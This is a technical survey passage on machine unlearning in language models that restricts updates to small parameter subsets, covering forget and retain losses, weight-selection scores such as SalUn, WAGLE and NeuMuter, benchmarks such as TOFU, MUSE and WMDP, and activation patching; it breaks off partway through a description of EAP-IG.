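# Targeted unlearning in language models by restricting updates to small parameter subsets

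## Forgetting by changing part of a model

Machine unlearning is the task of removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data deleted, authors and publishers object to large language models that reproduce their work, and developers want models that cannot help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted text would address all three concerns, but a full training run costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods therefore change the existing model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

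Most unlearning methods allow every weight in the model to change. A smaller group changes only part of the model (a few layers, some neurons, or individual weights scattered across the network) and freezes the rest. The intuition is that an edit should do less damage if it changes less of the model.

### The ideal and the usual objective

Two sets of examples define an unlearning problem. The *forget set* contains the examples whose knowledge the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, which is that the unlearned model should behave like a *retrained model*, one trained the same way on the retain set alone.

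When asked about a person absent from its training data, a retrained model guesses in fluent sentences and is usually wrong. An unlearned model that responds with silence or gibberish therefore does not meet this definition.

Most methods approach the ideal by minimizing a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as its behavior on the retain set drifts.

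### Forget losses

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that the model gives to the correct answer *y* after the question *x*. GA runs the same process backwards and minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The logarithm has no lower limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attributed the problem to the gradient. In a simple classifier, an example that the model has already forgotten still changes the weights as strongly as before, and the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. In language models, the result is what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's *utility*, meaning its performance on everything it should still do, quickly drops to zero.

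Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from direct preference optimization, a technique that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as the rejected ones:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The reference $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient times a factor $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_0^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 0.18 when the probability of an answer has fallen to a ten-billionth of its original value. For an answer of 50 tokens (the word pieces that models read and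 write), this means each token has become only about 37% less likely on average. For logistic regression, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the drift under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to GA.

The frozen copy causes problems of its own, according to Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*. Since the two models start out identical, the factor is close to 1 for every example early in the run, which is when NPO behaves like GA and does much of its damage. NPO also spends effort on examples that are already easy to forget. It matched the retrained model less well on the shorter half of the answers than on the longer half (0.58 against 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). Their variant, SimNPO, removes the reference and divides by the answer's length |y| instead:

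$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

This form sets the optional margin parameter to zero, its default. But without the reference model, the forget loss doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often moved far from the original and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss.

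### Retain losses

Two retain losses are common. One is ordinary training on the retain set, which minimizes $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ and so rewards correct answers. The other penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the original model's next-token predictions and the new model's:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \, \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

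It rewards sameness, including the original model's mistakes.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding each term to gradient ascent (GA) when a model has to forget a set of news articles. The original model scored 55.2 on questions about articles it should keep. The score fell to 0 after GA alone, to 27.3 when training on the retain set was added, and to 44.8 when the KL term was added instead. Much of the KL term's protection came from failing to forget, since that version also scored 50.2 on the articles it should have forgotten, compared with 33.1 for the model retrained without them.

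A retain loss can protect only what the retain set represents. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, found that when a model unlearned facts about a few invented authors, its knowledge of other invented authors dropped sharply, its knowledge of real authors dropped less, and its knowledge of general facts hardly declined. Freezing weights is attractive because it needs no examples of what to protect.

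### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two components. *Attention* moves information between positions, so that the vector for one word can draw on the words before it. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward part) then works on each position separately. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write its output as

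$$M = f(W_K x)\, W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where *x* is the incoming hidden state and *f* a nonlinear function. The first matrix turns *x* into a list of coefficients $m_i$, one for each *neuron*. The second matrix has one row per neuron, the *value vector* $v_i$, and the MLP adds each value vector to its output in proportion to the neuron's coefficient. On this reading the MLP resembles a lookup table: the first matrix recognizes a pattern, and the value vector supplies the content that goes with it. Many methods therefore search for facts in the MLPs. That MLPs are the main store is an assumption, though, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues list their neglect of attention among their study's limitations.

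The parts differ enormously in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many unlearning experiments use, the counts are as follows. (A neuron there has two incoming vectors, one more than the formula shows.)

| Part | Number in the model | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 218 million |
| Attention component | 32 | 42 million |
| MLP | 32 | 176 million |
| Neuron, with its value vector | 458,752 | 12,288 |
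| Value vector alone | 458,752 | 4,096 |
| Single weight | 8.03 billion | 1 |

Percentages therefore need a unit. A method that changes 10% of the value vectors in this model changes about 2.3% of its weights.

### Restricting the update

Restricted updating has a short exact statement:

$$\theta' = \theta + m \odot \Delta$$

An update restricted to part of a model can be written as θ′ = θ + *m* ⊙ Δ, where θ is the old weights, θ′ is the new weights and Δ is the update. The mask *m* is a list of zeros and ones, as long as θ, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Wherever the mask is 0, the weight keeps its old value exactly. The ones mark the *selected region*, which can be a whole layer, a set of value vectors or scattered single weights. *Localization* is any procedure that fills in the mask by estimating where the model stores or uses the targeted knowledge. A random mask also fits the equation,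 so it is the natural control in experiments.

Most methods apply the mask *m* at every training step. Training must then achieve all of the forgetting by changing only the selected weights, so the update Δ depends on *m*. Training every weight and then discarding part of the update gives a different model. The mask must also be applied to the optimizer's update, not just to the gradient, because AdamW, the usual optimizer in these experiments, can shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. A weight with zero gradient may therefore still change.

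Updating a few weights can still change how the frozen parts of a model behave, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. A change to one value vector, for example, alters what every later layer receives.

### Techniques that resemble it

The word "localized" also turns up on methods that restrict something other than weights. PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning), from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, restricts the loss. A separate language model marks the sensitive span in each answer, such as the genre an author writes in, and the forget loss applies only to the first three tokens of that span. At each of those positions it involves only the 5,000 candidate tokens to which the original model gave the highest scores, and it pulls their scores $z_i$ towards a common value *c*:

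$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (z_i - c)^2, \qquad K = 5000$$

Training makes the model's predictions less certain at the start of the sensitive phrase, so the model does not generate the rest. A KL term keeps its predictions for ordinary tokens close to the original ones, and training applies no loss to the later tokens of the sensitive phrase.

The position of the targeted tokens affects how well PALU forgets. With Llama-2-7B, targeting the first three tokens of the answer gave a forget quality (TOFU's measure of closeness to the retrained model) of 0.71, compared with 0.11 for three random tokens and 0.63 for the full answer. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the first three tokens gave 0.50, below the 0.58 for the full answer. PALU uses no weight mask and freezes no parameters, and the gradient from a single token position flows back through every layer.

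Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Unlike the losses of GA and NPO, the RMU loss acts on activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. It pushes the activations for hazardous text along a chosen direction and keeps those for harmless text near their original values. LUNAR, a later method, redirects activations towards the state in which the model responds that it cannot answer. RMU also restricts which weights are updated, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as working within a narrow window of MLP layers. The RMU loss can be combined with other masks, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues applied it to value vectors drawn from the entire model.

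*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses low-rank adapters (LoRA) for unlearning. LoRA requires the update to a weight matrix to be the product of two thin matrices, but it doesn't restrict which weights can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, training sets only 65,536 numbers, but their product can change all 16.8 million weights. Training the same number of values with a mask would change at most 65,536 weights.

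### How researchers test forgetting

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is one of three benchmarks that recur in this research, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's de facto testbed. It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because no other text mentions these authors, experimenters can make a true retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

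For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* by dividing the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, after adjusting for length. The benchmark's main measure, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A p-value above 0.05 usually counts as meaningful forgetting. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retain set and on questions about real authors and world facts, so a collapse in any one score greatly lowers the mean.

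A p-value is an awkward score. A high one means only that the test detected no difference, and differences are hard to detect with the 1% split, which has just 40 questions. The p-value also varies widely between set-ups. For Llama-2-7B models on the 5% split, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO, while Zhai and colleagues report 0.63 and 0.47, reversing the order. Some papers report the logarithm of the p-value, so negative forget qualities also appear in the literature.

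MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. In its News part the model must forget a set of BBC articles, and in its Books part the Harry Potter novels, while keeping what it knows from a fan encyclopedia about them. Two of its six criteria concern larger forget sets and repeated requests. The other four have a score each:

| Measure | What it captures | News: original / retrained | Books: original / retrained |
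|---|---|---|---|
| VerbMem | Overlap between the model's continuation of a forget-set passage and the real one | 58.4 / 20.8 | 99.8 / 14.3 |
| KnowMem, forget set | Overlap between the model's answers and the right answers | 63.9 / 33.1 | 59.4 / 28.9 |
| PrivLeak | Traces that the forget set was in the training data | −99.8 / 0 | −57.5 / 0 |
| KnowMem, retain set | The same question test on knowledge to keep | 55.2 / 55.0 | 66.9 / 74.5 |

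The retrained models score above zero on the forget set because guessing and common phrasing produce some overlap. An ideal unlearning method would match their score, so a score of zero is too low.

PrivLeak needs more explanation. An attacker can guess from a model's loss on a text whether the text was in its training data, and the AUC measures how well such guesses separate the forget set from unseen text of the same kind. Lee, Huang and colleagues define

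$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

and report it as a percentage. On News the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to a coin toss, and the original's is near 0, hence the −99.8. A strongly negative value means that the forget set still looks familiar to the model. A strongly positive one means that the model's loss on it is abnormally high, which also gives away that someone tried to remove it.

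WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, which is the target because no retrained model is available. On the 1,273 biology questions that *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used, accuracies between about 0.23 and 0.27 are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A broken model also scores 0.25, so experimenters pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses this pairing to compare its method with NPO and RMU.

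### The argument for changing few weights

The case for restricted updating has four links:

1. Knowledge has a place, and a localization procedure can find it.
2. Editing only that place spares everything else the model can do.
3. When fewer weights change, each of them can change more.
4. Larger changes survive when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight.

The first two links are older, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe them as an assumption that earlier work had not verified. The other two address a newer problem. Compression rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge, because the small updates of ordinary unlearning disappear in the rounding. Larger updates might survive, but they ruin the model if applied everywhere. The researchers proposed making larger updates only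 in the modules that matter most for the forget set. They report that this helps, but that the results are highly sensitive to the settings.

The links can fail separately. A random subset of weights can be as small as a well-chosen one, so large changes might survive compression even if knowledge is not stored in a specific place. And knowing exactly where the knowledge is stored would not by itself make any weight change enough to survive rounding.

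## Choosing weights by gradient and activation scores

One way to choose the mask that takes little compute is to score every part of the model and let only some parts change, usually those with the highest scores. The scores come from running the model on the forget set, and sometimes the retain set, and recording its gradients or activations. This doesn't require altering the model's internals to see how its answers change. The method's designer decides what to score, how to score it, and where to set the threshold.

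### The unit

Choosing individual weights allows the most selective edits, which helps because the 12,288 weights of one MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B may contribute to both wanted and unwanted knowledge. It also requires the longest mask. At one bit per weight, a mask for that model takes about a gigabyte, compared with 57 kilobytes for a mask over its MLP neurons.

Other methods score larger units. *NeuMuter* scores MLP neurons. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) introduces MemFlex, which scores whole modules, and leaves individual neurons to future work. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) scores entire layers. Scoring larger units averages out some of the noise in the gradients, but every weight inside a selected unit can then change, including those unrelated to the forget set.

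### Gradient saliency

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to a weight measures how fast the loss changes when that weight moves slightly. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, brought this score into unlearning. Their mask selects weight *i* if its forget gradient is large in either direction:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g^f_i| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g^f_i = \left.\frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

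Here θ₀ is the original model and τ is the threshold. SalUn computes the mask once, before unlearning starts, using the GA loss. Since the gradients of GA and NPO are identical at the original weights, both losses would produce the same mask.

Fan and colleagues applied SalUn to image models. For classifiers, they combined the mask with random labelling, which fine-tunes the model on forget-set images with wrong labels while training normally on the rest. The model had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Averaged over four measures, the gap from a retrained model was 7.15 percentage points with random labelling alone and 1.15 with the mask added.

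Nearly all of that improvement came from one measure, a membership-inference attack that predicts whether an image was in the training data. The gap on that measure fell from 24.5 points to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at 2.4. The mask also barely reduced GA's average gap, from 4.12 to 4.06.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) points out that the mask only determines which parts of the gradient reach the weights and does not change the loss. It also disputes that saliency explains the results in class unlearning.

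### Weighing forgetting against retention

A forget-only score doesn't account for a weight's other functions. The obvious remedy is to compare the forget gradient with the gradient of the retain loss, $g^r_i$. Suppose a method may change two of a model's four weights, whose gradient magnitudes are shown below in thousandths. Bold type marks the weights selected under each score.

| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Forget-to-retain ratio | Ratio after adding 0.1 to both |
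|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | **6** | 2 | 3 | **2.9** |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | **6** | **5.2** |
| D | 0.2 | 0.02 | **10** | 2.5 |

The forget-only score selects A and B, although a small change to A affects the retain loss twice as much as the forget loss. The ratio selects C and D, but D barely affects either loss and would have to change 40 times as much as A to have the same effect on the forget loss. Adding a constant to both gradients makes the ratio select B instead of D, so the size of the constant can determine which weights a ratio selects.

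*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the inverse of this ratio, with such a constant, to scale the change to each weight instead of to make a mask. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The per-parameter version subtracts less of this change from weights whose retain gradient is relatively large, so it needs no threshold.

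A small gradient on the retain set is weak evidence that a weight is safe to change. Training on the retain set drives these gradients towards zero, even for important weights, because at a minimum of the loss a tiny change to any weight makes almost no difference. A larger change can still do damage, and the gradient doesn't measure how much.

### WAGLE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, derived a score for language models that includes both losses. They asked how the forget loss would respond if someone scaled one weight $\theta_i$ by a factor of 1 + μ, for a small μ, and the model then readjusted to keep its retain loss at a minimum. The scaling changes the forget loss by about $\mu\,\theta_i g^f_i$. The readjustment shifts the weight by about $-\mu\, g^r_i/\gamma$, where γ is the curvature of the retain loss, and this changes the forget loss again. Adding the two effects and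 dropping μ gives the score:

$$S_i = \theta_i\, g^f_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_i\, g^f_i$$

WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and unfreezes the top ones. Computing the curvature for billions of weights is impractical, so the derivation assumes they all have the same curvature γ, which the experimenter chooses.

The choice of γ largely determines what the score measures. Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP. For a weight of 0.02, the second term is then larger whenever the retain gradient exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the ranking in effect follows the product of the two gradients. In the example above, weights A to D would score 128, 12, 1.5 and 0.004. They set γ to 10⁴ for removing the Harry Potter books and 10⁶ for removing toxic language, which makes the second term negligible and leaves $|\theta_i g^f_i|$, a known score from pruning research. If the four weights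 are equally large, WAGLE selects A and B in both cases. Although the formula contains a retain term, ranking by absolute value does not steer the selection away from weights that matter to the retain set.

WAGLE nevertheless improved on unlearning with all weights. These are the results on WMDP and MMLU for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr (chance level is 25%):

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
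|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| NPO, all weights | 33.2% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| NPO with WAGLE | 30.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% |

The gains on TOFU were smaller. With NPO, average utility rose from 0.56 to 0.62 and average forgetting barely changed (0.958 to 0.960). The forgetting average includes a redefined forget quality, which is higher when a model treats the forget set differently from the retain set and does not compare the model with a retrained one.

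The gains may come from freezing the weights that WAGLE leaves out of the update. With a small γ, at least one of the two gradients is close to zero for each of these weights. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, so it can move these weights almost as far as any others. Freezing them would prevent changes that contribute little to forgetting. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

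WAGLE's experiments showed that a weight's importance to the model as a whole is a poor guide to whether unlearning should change it. Wanda, a pruning method, scores weights by their size and the activations they receive. When NPO could change only the weights that Wanda would keep, average forgetting on TOFU fell from 0.96 to 0.33. WAGLE's selection favoured the MLPs and the value and output matrices of attention over the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to others.

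### MemFlex

MemFlex compares the directions of the two gradients as well as their sizes. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure, which they adapted from modules to value vectors. It replaces the answer to a forget-set question with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages over several repetitions. It then does the same for the retain set. A value vector enters the selected region if it meets two conditions:

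$$\cos(g^f, g^r) < \mu \quad \text{and} \quad \|g^f\| > \sigma$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method selects units where the forget-set gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain-set gradient. Each unit must contain more than one weight, because the cosine of two single numbers is always 1 or −1.

To select about 10% of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues set μ to 0.95 and σ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. This μ limit is lenient because it excludes only vectors whose two gradients lie within about 18 degrees of each other.

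Lee and colleagues also adapted WAGLE, by averaging the scores of the 4,096 weights in each value vector. Large positive and negative scores can cancel in the average, whereas the original method would select both kinds of weight. They acknowledge that their versions may not match the original designs, and they also ran WAGLE on individual weights. None of the methods they tested clearly beat random selection.

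### Activation scores

Activation scoring, which Chang, Thomason and Jia proposed in 2024, requires no gradients. For a neuron with value vector $v_i$ and coefficient $m_{i,t}$ at token *t*, the score is the average size of its contribution to the MLP's output over the *T* tokens of the text to be forgotten:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |m_{i,t}|\,\|v_i\|$$

For comparisons across the whole model, Lee and colleagues normalized the scores within each layer.

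The activation score measures how active a neuron is, which may have little to do with the forget set. A neuron that helps with grammar fires on nearly every sentence and can score as high as one that supplies an author's birthplace. Chang and colleagues tested several localization methods by deleting the neurons each method identified. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods found neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other passages.

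### NeuMuter's trained masks

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, replaced the fixed formula with a search. Their method, NeuMuter, attaches an adjustable multiplier between 0 and 1 to every MLP neuron, freezes all the model's weights, and trains only the multipliers. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = -L_{\text{CE}}(\text{forget set}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}(\text{neighbours}) + \eta\, R$$

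The first part rewards multipliers that make the model worse at predicting the forget set, as measured by the ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{CE}}$. The second penalizes changes in the model's predictions on "neighbours", copies of the forget-set passages in which BERT, an older language model, has replaced the words one by one. A neighbour keeps much of the original's grammar but loses its specific content, so this part protects neurons that serve general language. The third part, *R*, penalizes the number of muted neurons. The multipliers follow a "hard concrete" probability distribution, which can produce exact zeros and ones and still allows training by gradient.

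After training, NeuMuter keeps the multipliers of the selected neurons and resets all others to 1. Multiplying a neuron's output by 0.3 has the same effect as shrinking its value vector to 30% of its length, so the method is effectively a restricted weight update that can only shorten vectors. It needs no retain set.

Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on removing 32 memorized passages of 200 tokens each from GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. NeuMuter selected about 1% of the MLP neurons. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on nine language tasks stayed within 0.2 points of the original. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 17.9 after NeuMuter, 246 after a method that switches off neurons chosen by accumulated gradients, and about 7 million after GA.

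Muting 1% of the neurons is enough to suppress these passages, but the passages may not be stored only there. The penalty on muted neurons favors a small set that works, and other small sets might work too. The selected neurons also differed greatly in importance. NeuMuter selected more of them in the early layers, yet muting those in the first 10 layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced its recall of the passages by only 2.3%, while muting those in the later layers reduced it by 55%. Hou and colleagues did not test larger models or attention, and list both as limitations.

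### The threshold

The share of the model that may change varies enormously between methods:

| Method | Rule | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Forget gradient above the median | 50% of weights |
| WAGLE | Highest scores, share tuned for each task | Usually 80–95% of weights |
| MemFlex, as Lee and colleagues adapted it | Fixed limits on cosine and gradient size | About 10% of value vectors |
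| NeuMuter | Lowest multipliers, up to 5% of the sum of all multipliers | About 1% of MLP neurons |

NeuMuter's rule looks inconsistent with its result. The lowest 5% of the multipliers add up to at most 5% of the total, so the rule should select at least 5% of the neurons. The rule and the result are consistent only if almost all multipliers are exactly 1. In that case the cut-off is also 1, and the method selects every neuron whose multiplier is below 1.

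The best threshold depends on the task. In a SalUn experiment on an image generator, the model failed to forget the class "airplane" with 90% of its weights frozen. With only 10% frozen, it forgot the class, but the quality of its images declined. Fan and colleagues also found that larger forget sets required freezing more weights, which they attributed to the sets' greater effect on the model.

The fraction of weights to update also depends on the model's architecture. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applied SalUn to generators that produce an image in a single step. Unfreezing the usual 50% of the weights ruined the images, so updates had to be restricted to the top 5%.

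WAGLE, at the other extreme, changes 80–95% of the weights and protects the rest, so its results provide little evidence about whether knowledge occupies a small region.

### When pruning limits the choice

Compression sometimes limits which weights can be updated before any scores are applied. Pruning sets a large share of a model's weights to zero to make it more efficient to run. Those weights must stay at zero, so unlearning can change only the remaining ones. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much this restriction impairs unlearning and proposed a method, SAU, to reduce the effect.

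SAU scores each weight by its squared gradient, averaged over the forget set:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left(\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Squaring the gradients before averaging them keeps positive and negative values from canceling. If two examples give gradients of +3 and −3, their average is 0 but the average of their squares is 9. The score also approximates the Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in a weight alters the model's predictions. Within each layer, SAU unfreezes the 30% of surviving weights with the highest scores. In a model that has lost half its weights, 15% of the original number can then change.

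It then multiplies each surviving weight's gradient by a factor meant to make up for the pruned weights:

$$W_i = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{\text{surviving}} s_j}\sum_{\text{pruned}} s_j, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The following results are from using NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B forget 10% of the TOFU authors. The pruning removed the half of the weights closest to zero. Higher is better in every column, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

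| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Retrained | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| NPO, unpruned | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| NPO, half pruned | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| NPO with SAU, half pruned | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues call the forgetting column "memorization" and interpret the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 as a sign that the pruned model kept more of the targeted knowledge. The first two rows contradict this, since the original model has the lowest score. The pruned model lost utility, and SAU recovered about half of it.

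Pruning did weaken forgetting on WMDP. With NPO, a half-pruned Zephyr-7B scored 35% on the biology questions, compared with 27% without pruning and 31% with SAU. Pruning also lowered MMLU accuracy from 44% to 38%, and SAU raised it to 42%.

The experiments do not include a pruned model without unlearning, so they cannot separate the effect of having fewer adjustable weights from the damage caused by pruning itself. That damage can be severe. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same kind of pruning usually left utility near 0.01, with or without SAU. Gentler pruning methods did less damage, and with them SAU sometimes lowered the overall score by a few hundredths.

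The mask probably accounts for more of SAU's benefit than the multiplier does. If pruned and surviving weights have similar scores, the multiplier $W_i$ is about $1 + 0.1\,s_i$ in a half-pruned model. A typical gradient of 0.001 gives a score of 10⁻⁶ and a multiplier of 1.0000001. Even a much larger multiplier would mostly cancel out, because the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the multiplier improved the overall score by 8.5% on average. The printed formula cannot explain a gain of that size unless the code rescales the scores first.

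## Choosing weights by tracing what causes an answer

Causal localization, unlike gradient and activation scoring, replaces part of the model's internal computation as it runs and measures how much the answer changes. If replacing a component's output turns a right answer into a wrong one, that component helped cause the right answer.

### Activation patching

The basic technique is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the example that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The procedure is as follows:

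1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so swapping activations between them has little effect on components that handle the language or the type of question. The test finds only components that handle what differs between the prompts, so a different pair can identify different components in the same model.

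The direction of the swap also matters. Researchers usually call the prompt with the right answer clean and the altered one corrupted. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If an answer requires two components together, corrupting either one ruins it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component alone is enough, corrupting one has no effect.

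This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) become active only when another head fails. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A very important component can therefore look unimportant when researchers disable it to test its role.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to look for facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model was less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time and computed its indirect effect:

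$$\text{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised subject, one clean state}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised subject})$$

Meng and colleagues' main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. From this, they hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and recall them when the model processes its name.

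In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the measure of success or the method of corruption could change which components appear to matter. With slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can give the right answer without any restoration.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. The cost grows quickly when researchers want to test *edges*, the connections from the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models in this research, has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all these swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its score for the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

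$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt *s*, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. The formula multiplies the size of the swap by the model's sensitivity to it.

This estimate fails when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's confidence in the right answer equals the activation up to a ceiling of 1. The swap would reduce the confidence from 1 to 0. But a small change to an activation of 2 doesn't affect the confidence, so the gradient and the edge's EAP score are both zero.

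Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), has five steps:

1. Prepare pairs of clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens. The method blends the prompts position by position, so each token needs a counterpart.
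2. Run the model on both prompts and record the difference in each component's output, $z'_u - z_u$.
3. Create *m* blended inputs along a straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), *z′*, to the clean prompt's, *z*.
4. Compute the gradient for each blended input and multiply the average by the difference from step 2:

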